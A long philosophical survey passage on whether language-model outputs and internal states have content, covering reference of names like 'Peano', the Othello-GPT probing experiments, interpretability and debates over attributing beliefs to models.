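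He gives several reasons to expect such a gap. Forward models help control movement, but people are very unlikely to discover much about them by introspection. Some representations in perception and movement may also be too fine-grained for ordinary words, which people developed for talking to each other. And if representations of the body are part of almost every conscious state, as Rupert supposes, almost every conscious state may have parts that do not directly control what the person reports.

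On Rupert's view, a philosopher who reflects on the nature of her experience is constructing a theory, using the same abilities that people use to think about the planets or other people's motives. If she feels that she has direct access to the truth, evolution could have produced that feeling because it helps people act quickly. Rupert doesn't claim to have a theory of consciousness, and he suspects that the word "consciousness" may not refer to a single kind of thing.

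Rupert's later paper *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology* applies a similar argument to the methods of cognitive science. Francisco Varela had proposed giving a special role to the reports of people trained to observe their own experience, partly because science itself depends on conscious observation. Rupert agrees that cognitive science must eventually explain how people do science, but he doesn't agree that it must accept their descriptions of experience in advance. For example, a religious man may feel that his relationship with God structures everything he experiences, but psychologists do not have to include God in their models.

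Rupert would treat reports as one kind of data alongside brain scans and button presses. He discusses an experiment in which Antoine Lutz and colleagues trained people to report on their own states. The reports correlated with brain activity that was related to how their brains responded to a shape in a stereogram and how they reacted when they saw it. He considers this interesting but ordinary science, since the correlations, rather than any special authority, made the reports informative.

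A defender of first-person evidence can accept much of this. Rupert cites a large body of research showing that introspection is unreliable, but much of it concerns people's mistakes about *why* they did something. A man who is wrong about why he chose a pair of socks may still be right that his tooth hurts. The defender can add that the way a toothache feels is what he wants a theory to explain, not a theory he has constructed, and he can reasonably complain if the theory explains only why people say "ouch".

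Internal externalism also leaves her more room than Rupert's argument suggests. A state that controls a report may both repeat another vehicle's content and be about that vehicle, so it could carry information about the visual state itself, such as its duration. Researchers would have to find out by experiment how much such information these states carry, because inheriting content doesn't settle it.

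But even a very reliable report that a tooth hurts would not show that science can't explain the pain. Rupert is right that the feeling of certainty that comes with the pain does not extend to this further claim. His argument weakens the claim for anyone who accepts it just because of how pain seems. It is less effective against someone with a separate argument that facts about experience cannot be derived from facts about the brain, although such an argument is hard to state without relying at some point on how pain seems.

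## The name "Peano" in a language model's output: whether a machine's words refer

A state that controls what a person says may get its content from another state in her brain. If a language model's words have content, they must get it from outside the model, since the model learned them from text that people wrote. Suppose a chatbot produces the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Kurt Gödel proved that, so the sentence looks false. But it is false only if "Peano" refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine's words can refer to anyone.

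It helps to separate three claims:

1. The output has a public meaning. The word "Peano" in it refers to Peano, and the sentence is false.
2. The model itself refers to Peano, as a speaker does when she uses his name to talk about him.
3. The model has a thought with that content, so some state inside it represents Peano as having proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

Suppose a man who knows no Hungarian reads a Hungarian sentence aloud from a card. The sentence has a public meaning, but he isn't talking about anyone and doesn't have the thought it expresses. The third claim can also be true without the second, since people can think about Peano without mentioning him.

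### The octopus and the coconut

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known sceptical case in 2020. As Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they define *form* as any observable realization of language, such as marks on paper, pixels or bytes, and *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning, because its training data includes only one side of that relation.

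Bender and Koller imagine a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land, an example Koch discusses in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). Even if the octopus learned to use "coconut" exactly as those people do, Bender and Koller think it would not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and cannot connect the word to coconuts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a model learns patterns in what people say about the world, not patterns in the world itself, and that when it outputs "Paris is the capital of France", the reader supplies the connection with the city.

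*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-technology researchers surveyed thought that a model trained only on text could gain some real understanding of language.

One reply to the sceptics is that words can have meaning without contact with things. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People do not learn what a prime number or a quark is by perceiving one, and a model can learn from text how these words relate to others. But this reply works better for "prime" than for "Peano". Twin Earth could have its own Peano, whose name has the same relations to other words, so these relations can't determine which of the two men the name stands for.

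### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, observe that Bender and Koller mainly ask whether a model could *learn* how words relate to things. A word could have that relation to a thing even if the system that produced the word had never learned the relation.

They compare two cases. At a picnic, ants crawling through the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke knows of Peano only from a one-sentence article that credited Peano with the proof, and he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. As in Kripke's cases, the history of the name connects Luke to Peano, even though Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is false.

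Now suppose a language model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. The model has had no contact with Peano and could not recognise him, but the same is true of Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's training text is more than form, because it consists of words people have used to refer to things. The history of that use could give the model's words their reference even if the model has no access to it.

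They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to send messages like "Get me out of here!", most people would presumably accept that he was talking about things outside the chamber. The case suggests that a connection through text can be enough for reference. But a sceptic can say that Izzy refers because he has wants and intentions that a model lacks.

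Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They do not claim to have proved that the words refer, but they think the model might belong to such a community, mainly because systems like ChatGPT converse in fairly ordinary ways and so look more like Luke than like the ants. This evidence is weak, since Bender and Koller's octopus would also converse well.

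Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history generally grounds its reference. He draws on work about contrastive explanations, which explain why one thing is the case rather than another. A man's dislike of coffee may explain why he ordered tea rather than coffee, but not why he ordered a drink at all. Similarly, the history of "water" might explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything. If so, something else must make a string with that history refer, and a speaker's intention is an obvious candidate.

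### How a name could reach a model

Koch argues for a more definite conclusion than Mandelkern and Linzen do. He holds that many words in model outputs refer, and to the same things as when people use them. This is the first of the three claims, and he leaves aside what a model might itself intend to refer to. He assumes that current models have no mental states, because his argument is stronger if it succeeds under that assumption.

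He divides Kripke's theory into two parts. The first concerns how a name gets its reference, for example when parents name a baby. A text-only model can't point at a baby, although it could in principle introduce a name by a description and let its users adopt it. The second part, which is the one that matters for "Peano", concerns how a name passes from one speaker to the next. A chatbot might pick up the name from a user's message, but most models do not learn from these messages, so the connection would last only for that conversation. The more important route is the training text, whose writers were links in chains that lead back to Peano.

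Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, uses Gareth Evans's theory of names to reach a similar view. In Evans's theory, the "producers" of a naming practice are roughly the people whose dealings with a person keep the name attached to him. Others only use the practice. Grindrod thinks models can use names meaningfully but cannot be producers.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think externalism is right for machines, but they propose changing existing versions because these are too closely tied to features of human speakers. They imagine a neural network called SmartCredit that gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550. Programmers trained it on millions of old cases by comparing its scores with those of human assessors. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The calculations inside the network don't seem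 to explain this, but its history might.

For names, they suggest that a machine can denote the main causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of what it learned under the name "Peano" ultimately came from Peano, its word refers to him, even if some of the information is false. This view is close to Koch's, but the two can give different results. Luke's only information under "Peano" concerns a proof that Gödel gave. If Gödel counts as the source of this information, Luke's word seems to refer to Gödel, although the chain for the name leads to Peano. A model that had learned from thousands of accurate pages about Peano would not have this problem.

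### The intention to use a name as others do

A model without intentions seems unable to meet Kripke's condition that each new speaker must intend to use a name as the person he heard it from did. Koch points out that the condition could mean several things:

- The speaker must have a particular person in mind and intend to refer to that person.
- The speaker must intend to refer to whoever others use the name for.
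- The speaker must not intend to use the name differently from others.

It is also unclear whether the condition applies when a speaker first picks up the name or every time she uses it.

A model with no intentions meets the condition on the third reading, because it can't intend to use the name differently. Koch thinks that the condition, properly understood, is no obstacle, and that training can preserve the reference of the words in the training text. But the third reading is easy to satisfy. A parrot that picked up "Peano" from its owner doesn't intend to use the name differently either. Even if we accept that the word still refers to Peano when the parrot repeats it, as it does in a recording on an answering machine, that gives us no reason to think the parrot is referring to him.

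Mandelkern and Linzen consider a requirement between these extremes, that a speaker have at least an implicit intention to go along with other speakers. Speakers can't need to think "I am using this name as my community does", because children use names successfully before they can think anything of the kind, though they may still have the implicit intention. Ants have no such intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could have one.

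How people use a name after the model produces it may also be relevant. Suppose a student first sees the name "Peano" in a chatbot's answer and asks her teacher when Peano was born. She seems to be asking about Giuseppe Peano, even though she got the name from a machine. If she had got it from the ants, her question would have had no such connection to him. The model therefore seems able to pass a name on. But a photocopier can do that too, so the example supports the first claim but not the second.

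*Technohybridism* (2026) raises the related question of whether model outputs change a community's use of words. If chatbots regularly used "Peano" for someone else and people copied them, the name's reference might eventually change. People could cause this change by intending to speak as others do, regardless of any intentions the models had.

Some people who think that a model's outputs have meaning don't rely on Kripke's chains. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but argues that its outputs can still be meaningful and true or false in a derivative way that depends partly on the intentions behind the system's design. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's use of the causal theory needlessly controversial and proposes an account inspired by J. L. Austin. Koch has since defended the Kripkean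 approach.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against all three claims:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produces it has certain intentions.
2. Language models do not have these intentions.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what she said to be false, because she meant the animal. Her intention therefore outweighs her audience's most natural interpretation.

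They then extend the point to words that are not ambiguous. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and something has to determine which one a speaker is using. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but means footwear in Canadian English. Convention limits what Sita can mean by the word, but her intention determines which conventions apply.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing to how models work. A model processes tokens, which often do not correspond to words, and the same type of network can process images or proteins. Its training rewards it only for predicting the next token, and it usually selects tokens partly by chance. They conclude that if a model has beliefs at all, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to follow which.

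They accept that people can refer to things they know nothing about, but insist on Kripke's condition. In their version of the Peano case, Lucy reads about Peano on an unreliable webpage. She defers to the page's author because she acquires a concept from the page, and this concept explains her later uses of the name. If she then gives the name to a pet aardvark, she acquires a second concept. They argue that a model has no concepts that could explain its uses of a name in this way, and that its outputs have only *ersatz meaning*, which readers give them by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. This pretence can still be a useful way to learn things.

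The second premise is less secure than they suggest. Inferring from a model's training that it has beliefs only about tokens is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The mismatch between tokens and words also matters little, since the letters on a page don't match units of meaning either, and people read them without difficulty. anotherpanacea adds in *Denotation Without Answerability* that a description of the brain in terms of neurons would not mention intentions either, although people have them.

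Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue similarly against Cappelen and Dever that if a model has one encoding for the name "Muhammad", derived mainly from a famous boxer, it would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. But the encoding is the same only at the first stage of processing. Grindrod explains that earlier systems gave a word like "bank" a single fixed list of numbers, whereas current models revise the list to fit the surrounding words. A model can therefore be in different states for the two kinds of bat. This removes one reason for thinking that a model couldn't intend one of them, though it doesn't show that it does.

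The first premise also has difficulties. Sita's case shows that an intention can outweigh the context, but it doesn't show that a word means nothing when there is no intention. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot answers that bats can, the question might be enough to determine which meaning of "bat" is relevant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss this exchange and deny that there is any fact about what "bat" means in it. Yet they accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because the copier preserves what the author meant. So the intention need not belong to the device that produces the marks.

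They reply that a model does not preserve its input as a copier does. This is a better argument against whole sentences having meaning than against names referring. A chatbot's sentence may be one that nobody has written before, in which case it has no earlier author whose meaning it could preserve. But the name "Peano" in it did come from people who were referring to Peano. If his name, cut from a newspaper, can still refer to him when someone pastes it into a new sentence, a name in a model's output might still refer too. The disagreement is then about whether a model preserves enough of the words' history when it recombines them.

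Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that writes the same strings as English speakers but means wildly different things by them. A model trained on this community's text would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. The two philosophers use the case against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who hold that models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But an externalist can regard it as a Twin Earth case for machines. Oscar and Toscar would also write the same sentences about "water", although for an externalist their words refer to different liquids. A model's inability to detect such a difference doesn't show that its words have no reference.

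### Whether words refer at all

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy object to externalism itself. They first observe that Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are all names like "Peano" or words for natural kinds like "water". It is hard to say what thing in the world the history of "democracy" would lead back to. Other words depend on the speaker's situation. If a chatbot writes "here", it is unclear what place the word could refer to, and "us" and "them" often depend on whom the speaker has in mind.

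This limits how far the Peano argument extends but does not refute it for the name "Peano". Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, suggests that chains of communication fix the reference of names, while the model's internal organization fixes the reference of other words, such as colour words.

Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that words do not refer, whether people or machines produce them. People do the referring, using their concepts and internal models of the world. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader exactly the same marks, and on this view the difference lies in the reader, who suspects that Luke meant something. Baggio and Murphy conclude that neither a language model nor its words can refer.

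They test the idea that history matters by imagining a model that learned only from ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, but became as fluent as one that learned from Wikipedia. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical significance. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that its words would not refer, because no one had used the strings in its training data to refer to anything. The example counts against Mandelkern and Linzen only if the words of the model that learned from Wikipedia also fail to refer, and an externalist has no reason to accept that.

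Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with denying that "Peano" in an output has any connection to Peano. "Peano taught in Bologna" would then be false only under a reader's interpretation, which would make it harder to hold model outputs to a standard of truth. They therefore suggest that outputs can be *about* a subject without referring to it. A machine-written summary of research on electrons is about electrons because the same claims would be about electrons if a person made them. This view keeps much of the first claim under another name but still rejects the second.

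### From a word's history to a thought

Rhee accepts that a model's words may have inherited their reference from human use, but thinks this leaves out an important part of the explanation. The history of "Paris" connects the word to a city, but doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas, or why it connects the Louvre with the French city. Rhee proposes that a word has a *referential profile*, the organized set of descriptions, distinctions, inferences and corrections through which people use it to pick something out. On this proposal, text contains traces of these profiles, and training turns the traces into numerical patterns that guide what the model writes. The model would then have a derivative kind of reference without human understanding.

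An externalist could object that reference doesn't need such a rich profile, since Luke can refer to Peano while knowing only one sentence about him. But Luke treats "Peano" as a person's name, and he could ask when Peano lived or accept that someone else gave the proof. A chain alone would not explain this. Rhee's proposal therefore seems to matter less for the word's public meaning than for whether what the model does counts as referring.

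The arguments bear on the three claims as follows:

| Argument | The output has a public meaning | The model refers | The model has a thought with that content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Not clearly separated from the other claims | Against | Against: it cannot learn what the words mean |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | For, but not decisively | Left open | Not addressed |
| Koch | For names and kind terms | Not addressed | Assumed to be false |
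| Cappelen and Dever | For | For, on a notion that requires no thoughts | Not needed for their view |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Against | Against | Against |
| Baggio and Murphy | Outputs can be about things but do not refer | Against | Against |
| Rhee | For, in a derivative form | Possibly, in a derivative form | Against human understanding |

The case for the first claim is fairly strong for names. Its defenders don't have to attribute a mind to the machine, because a name has derived content even when a person uses it. Grindrod makes the converse point that a model's outputs could still be meaningful if the model didn't meet the conditions for having thoughts. For the same reason, a chatbot's sentence about Peano is no evidence that the chatbot is thinking about him.

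Evidence for the third claim would have to come from inside the model, and it could also affect the second. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow a speaker's intentions to be implicit. On their account, a speaker implicitly intends to say something if her thought explains what she says, and her implicit beliefs consist of inner units that correspond to things and vary with their properties. The unit in the man's brain came to be about Charlie without his intending to defer to anyone. If a state inside a model could come to be about Peano in some similarly basic way, and if it explained why the model produced his name, the model would have much of what they say it lacks. We cannot tell whether the model contains such a state from the history of the name or from the model's training objective.

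## Othello-GPT: what fixes the content of a network's inner states

A chatbot is too large for anyone to search it thoroughly for a state about Peano. Researchers have learned more from a small network that only continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. They can work out the board position after every move, so they can check whether the network's activations match it.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then turns the trapped discs over. A list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" therefore records where the discs went, but not which colour each one shows now. A person would have to replay the game to find out which moves are legal next.

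### From lists of moves to a board

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is an experiment that Kenneth Li and colleagues first published in 2022. Li's team trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or describing the board. It learned to give high probabilities to legal moves. There are far too many positions for it to have memorised them all. In one test, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The network did just as well on those games as on the others.

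The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board.

This alone doesn't show that the network keeps track of the board. The activations might store only the list of moves, while the probe learned the rules of Othello during its own training and computed the position from the moves. Or, as with any probe, the network might never use what the probe reads. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations so that a probe read a white disc where it had read a black one. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could produce that board.

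In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that a simpler kind of probe can read the board if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Under this scheme, a disc that isn't flipped changes category every turn. "Black disc on E4" may therefore be a natural label for the researchers but a poor match for the distinction the network uses.

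### What later work corrected

Later research has made Othello-GPT seem less like a player who knows the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 suggestion by Lin and colleagues that the network uses thousands of narrow rules, each covering particular patterns of discs, to get from the board to its predictions. This changes the account of how the network uses the board, but not the evidence that it tracks the board. Also in 2024, Vafa and colleagues proposed stricter tests of whether a network's inner model is coherent, and applied them to Othello, navigation and logic puzzles. Networks that did well on the older tests varied in how coherent their inner models were, and the results for city maps were poor.

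Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the rules of Othello work like a grammar, allowing some strings and forbidding others. Tracking a board is therefore weak evidence that a network can represent the physical world. Research on general language models provides further evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, which had learned only from text. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, produced particular outputs. States for possible rhyming words were active before it wrote a line of verse. It answered some questions by combining two separately stored facts. The same states were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, and only the last steps were specific to one language.

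The Othello experiments tested one inner state at a time, whereas this work follows how one state leads to another. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention a negative result, the "reversal curse", in which a model handles a statement of the form "A is B" but fails with "B is A". They suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but very complex and dependent on context.

### The board or the text

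A network's inner state can carry information about a board without representing it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks what more a text-only model would need for its states to represent the world. Following Shea, he holds that a match between inner states and the world counts as representation only if the system exploits that match.

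A network's activations can match the world only because they match something else that resembles it. Abdou and colleagues found that language models respond to words for similar colours with similar activations, so the relations among the activations modestly resemble the relations among the colours. But people also use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the models may be relying on the pattern in the words, which happens to resemble the pattern in the colours.

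Williams therefore sets two conditions. The first, *causal sensitivity*, requires later processing to respond to the relations between the inner states. He finds some evidence of this in an experiment by Merullo and colleagues. When a model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, certain layers added a list of numbers to its activations. Adding the same list while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". However, the addition made no difference in 37% of cases.

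The other condition, *success relevance*, requires that a closer match with the world help the system succeed at its task. A language model's task is not obvious. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams uses the model's training history to choose between these descriptions of its task. Training on next-word prediction rewards whatever people are likely to write, true or not. When human raters then reward helpful and honest answers, the truth of an answer helps explain why the model still gives answers of that kind.

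Even a model whose only task is prediction might use a representation of the world to make its predictions. To test this, Williams proposes changing the model's activations to match either the facts or the statistics of the text more closely, and seeing which change does more for the model's success. The test requires cases where the facts and the statistics differ, such as countries that people mention more often with their largest city than with their capital. Chen and colleagues have done part of this test. When they pushed two models' activations away from a city's true coordinates, the models became worse at naming the country it is in. But they didn't compare this with the effect of changing how closely the activations match the statistics of the text, and they scored the answers for truth although both models had learned only to predict text.

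Othello-GPT does fairly well on these conditions. Whether a move is legal depends on several squares in a line, so to respond correctly to a change on one square, the network has to be sensitive to how its states for different squares are related. Thousands of narrow rules could provide this sensitivity as well as one general rule. It is harder to separate the board from the text, because the moves in the lists are the ones the board allows. The impossible boards help, because no list of legal moves leads to them, so there are no statistics about what usually comes next, yet the network's predictions still fit the board. The network could have learned local patterns in the lists that extend to these boards, but if those patterns have to keep track of which discs have turned over, it is unclear how following them differs from following the board.

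### The vector grounding problem

Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have any meaning beyond what people read into them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about the long lists of numbers, or *vectors*, that language models work with. They answer that a state is about something if it meets two requirements. It must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because carrying that information was useful.

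Text can provide the information, since people who live in the world wrote it. People learn about quarks and ancient cities in a similarly indirect way. For the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. For example, a state meets both requirements if it carries the information that Peano was Italian and training preserves the state because it leads to correct answers about him.

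Raters can reward only answers that they believe to be true, so training selects for agreement with the raters and favours true answers only where the raters are right. If they all thought that Peano had proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, training would favour that mistake. Selecting for agreement is probably enough for ordinary facts, on which raters are mostly right.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about whether training on prediction alone is enough to give a network's inner states content. They find this most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the position helps a network predict the next move. On their account, a camera or a robotic body is neither necessary nor sufficient for such content. If engineers attach a language model to a robot just to translate instructions into commands, the model's states gain no new content.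 The contents of a model's states may also not match human concepts, because the model has learned under very different pressures.

### A twin for Othello-GPT

In one imaginary world, people play Othello and write down their moves. In another, nobody has thought of the game, but two business partners divide up 64 accounts, which their clerks list in eight rows of eight. The partners take turns claiming accounts. A claim is valid only if it closes off a line of accounts that the other partner holds, and those accounts then pass to the claimant. The clerks record the claims as "F5 D6 C3". By coincidence, the two worlds produce exactly the same records.

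Engineers in both worlds train the same kind of network, from the same starting weights, on the same lists in the same order, so the resulting networks are identical. A probe gives the same readings in both, and changing an activation has the same effect. A researcher in the Othello world says that a certain state represents a black disc on E4, while her counterpart in the other world says that it represents the first partner's ownership of account E4.

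The theories of content disagree about whether both can be right:

- **Dretske's theory** allows the contents to differ, because during training the state went with a disc in one world and with ownership in the other. But in both worlds it also went with a certain pattern in the list of moves, and the theory doesn't determine which of these the state is about.
- **Fodor's theory** favours the pattern in the list. Discs affect the network only through the lists, and the lists would have the same effect if there were no discs. Both networks' states are then about text.
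- **Teleosemantics**, and the similar account of Coelho Mollo and Millière, can make the contents differ. In the Othello world, tracking the discs helped the network predict the next move, and in the other world tracking the accounts did. One could object, as Agar did about rabbits and dogs, that what really helped was tracking whatever follows these rules.
- **Structural correspondence** can't separate the worlds by itself, because the board and the accounts have the same structure. On Williams's approach, the task has to do it, and both networks have the task of predicting the next code.
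- **Rupert's best test theory** applies only to natural kinds, and neither black discs nor ownership is an obvious example.

Suppose the twins were trained further, with Othello players rating one network's advice about their games and the partners rating the other's advice about their accounts. Even if the ratings were identical, one network would have the task of helping people with discs and the other of helping people with accounts. On Williams's approach, this difference would be a reason to assign them different contents.

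For networks that only predict, the most plausible content may be more abstract. If a computer program had generated the lists and nobody had ever touched a disc, the same network would have resulted, and we could explain its successes in the same way. The explanation has to mention a position with 64 places, each of which is empty or belongs to one of two sides, but it doesn't have to mention discs or accounts. On this reading, the twins share a content because their histories have this structure in common, so the case is no objection to externalism. If a later state in the network takes its content from the state for E4, as internal externalism allows, its content will be abstract in the same way.

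### Reading beliefs from activations

If content depends on history, activations alone may not reveal it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) discusses this difficulty for *thought logging*, a project he supports. He wants researchers to build a system that takes a full description of an AI's computations and lists the AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning and an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win.

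It would have to distinguish attitudes as well as topics. A system that expects a war is very different from one that aims at a war, although both represent war. Current methods are a long way from this. Probes use *information*, meaning what causes a state, while interventions use the state's effects. The two methods agree in Othello-GPT. But to train a probe, researchers must already know when the feature they are looking for is present, which is much harder outside a board game. Another method, the *sparse autoencoder*, finds states that may correspond to concepts without researchers having to choose the concepts beforehand. In one Claude model, it found a state that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened the state, the model brought up the bridge constantly. But other bridges could also activate the state, and a list of active concepts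 does not show how they combine into a thought.

The twins add a further problem, because a log based only on their computations would have to be the same for both. Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with externalism:

1. The log can take facts about the environment into account. It could then mention discs in one world and accounts in the other, but it may be unclear which facts are relevant, and some may be unknown.
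2. The log can record only narrow content. For the twins, it might say that E4 belongs to the side about to move, without saying what E4 is.
3. The log can mix the two, using facts about the environment where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere. It could say "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

The best option depends on what the log is for. Narrow content is enough to predict the network's next output, but an auditor who wants to know whether the network has information about someone's money needs more than that. The mixed approach seems the most practical.

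Cappelen and Dever believe that language models have minds, but they are more doubtful about what inner states can reveal. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that finding a representation by *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a network's internal mechanisms, is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state.

To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker whose brain contains the full rules of grammar but rarely uses them to produce sentences. She relies on shortcuts, which her brain occasionally checks against the rules and corrects. Cappelen and Dever say that she is still following the rules, though someone who watched her brain while she spoke would find only the shortcuts. They then imagine that the rules are outside her head. If other people's corrections keep her shortcuts in line with the grammar, she can follow it without having its rules in her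 brain. This is a kind of externalism about *how* someone thinks, as well as what she thinks about.

If they are right, Othello-GPT can follow the rules of Othello even though it uses thousands of narrow rules, because training shaped those narrow rules to fit legal games. But this makes rule-following rather easy. A table of the legal moves for a few thousand positions would also count as following the rules if someone had corrected it against them. The speaker's case is more convincing because we already take her to be a thinker who can notice and correct her own mistakes.

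Cappelen and Dever use pictures to argue that finding a representation isn't sufficient. Researchers sometimes construct the image that most strongly activates part of a network, see a dog's snout in it, and conclude that this part detects snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and that the researchers supplied the label. Something about the network would have to make it an image of a snout. The twins illustrate the same point, since researchers in the two worlds label the same probe reading differently.

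The objection is weaker against the Othello interventions, because they do more than label a state. They show that the state varies with the board position and that the network uses it accordingly, which is much of what several theories of content require. Cappelen and Dever allow that such findings might support conclusions about content if combined with further philosophical argument. Their argument therefore shows that interpretability research needs a theory of content, but it doesn't show that the research can't help discover mental states.

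### From a board to a mind

Othello-GPT may represent a position without having anything like a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière state that having states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Chalmers likewise suggests that researchers could speak of a system's goals and models in a sense weak enough to apply to a thermostat, and leave open whether the system has beliefs.

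Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust inner representations, since the models meet conditions from each of the main families of theories they examine. But they require more of beliefs and desires, which also have to guide action in a fairly stable way. There is little evidence of this in Othello-GPT. It was trained to predict moves, not to win, so we don't need to suppose that it wants to win.

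The evidence about chatbots is more mixed. In one study, ChatGPT-3 played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. It tended to offer more if it had earlier played the second role. Programs that use language models to write software now break a large job into parts, test the results and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe them as having goals and beliefs about the code.

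Goldstein and Levinstein see complications in the fact that users set these programs' goals and that the programs they discuss start each session without memories of earlier ones. Small changes in wording can also make a model behave very differently, which they consider perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own goals, and another is that the changing behaviour serves a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Both replies make it harder to test whether models have beliefs and desires, since almost any inconsistency could count as a new agent or a new way to please. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open and call for research on how stable models' plans are under different prompts.

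*Deflationists* hold that all attributions of mental states to language models are mistaken. Some warn that such attributions encourage misplaced trust. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two of their main strategies. One, the *robustness strategy*, appeals to the models' failures. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor should suspect she has memorised answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes a minor detail, we have less reason to credit it with the ability the problem was meant to test.

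Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning but think that deflationists often apply it too quickly. A failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains it equally well. Models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three chunks rather than separate letters, so the failure may come from its input rather than its reasoning. People also make predictable mistakes, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the subject. Many people who know that the Ark story is about Noah still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark.

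These replies work best against single failures. If nearly every rewording changed a model's apparent beliefs, explaining each change separately would no longer help, because the model would have no stable belief that could explain what it does.

The *etiological strategy* uses a system's causal history to offer another explanation of its behaviour. For example, when a chatbot writes that it is lonely, a deflationist can say that it learned from text in which people described their loneliness. That is a good reason not to take the sentence as evidence of loneliness. The strategy is less effective against the evidence from Othello-GPT, which doesn't depend on self-reports. The network's training history helps explain how it came to track the board, and on several theories of content, that history also helps determine what the network's states are about.

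Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest alternative. They think people's ordinary habit of attributing mental states gives some reason to credit language models with beliefs, desires and knowledge, as long as we don't assume much about what such states must be like. They recommend much more caution about conscious experience. Their position relies a good deal on a habit that also leads people to attribute moods to cars and intentions to the weather. They answer that a chatbot, unlike a car, gives coherent replies on many subjects. How well this supports attributing a particular belief still depends on whether the replies stay coherent when the questions change.

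## Removed attention heads: redundancy inside language models

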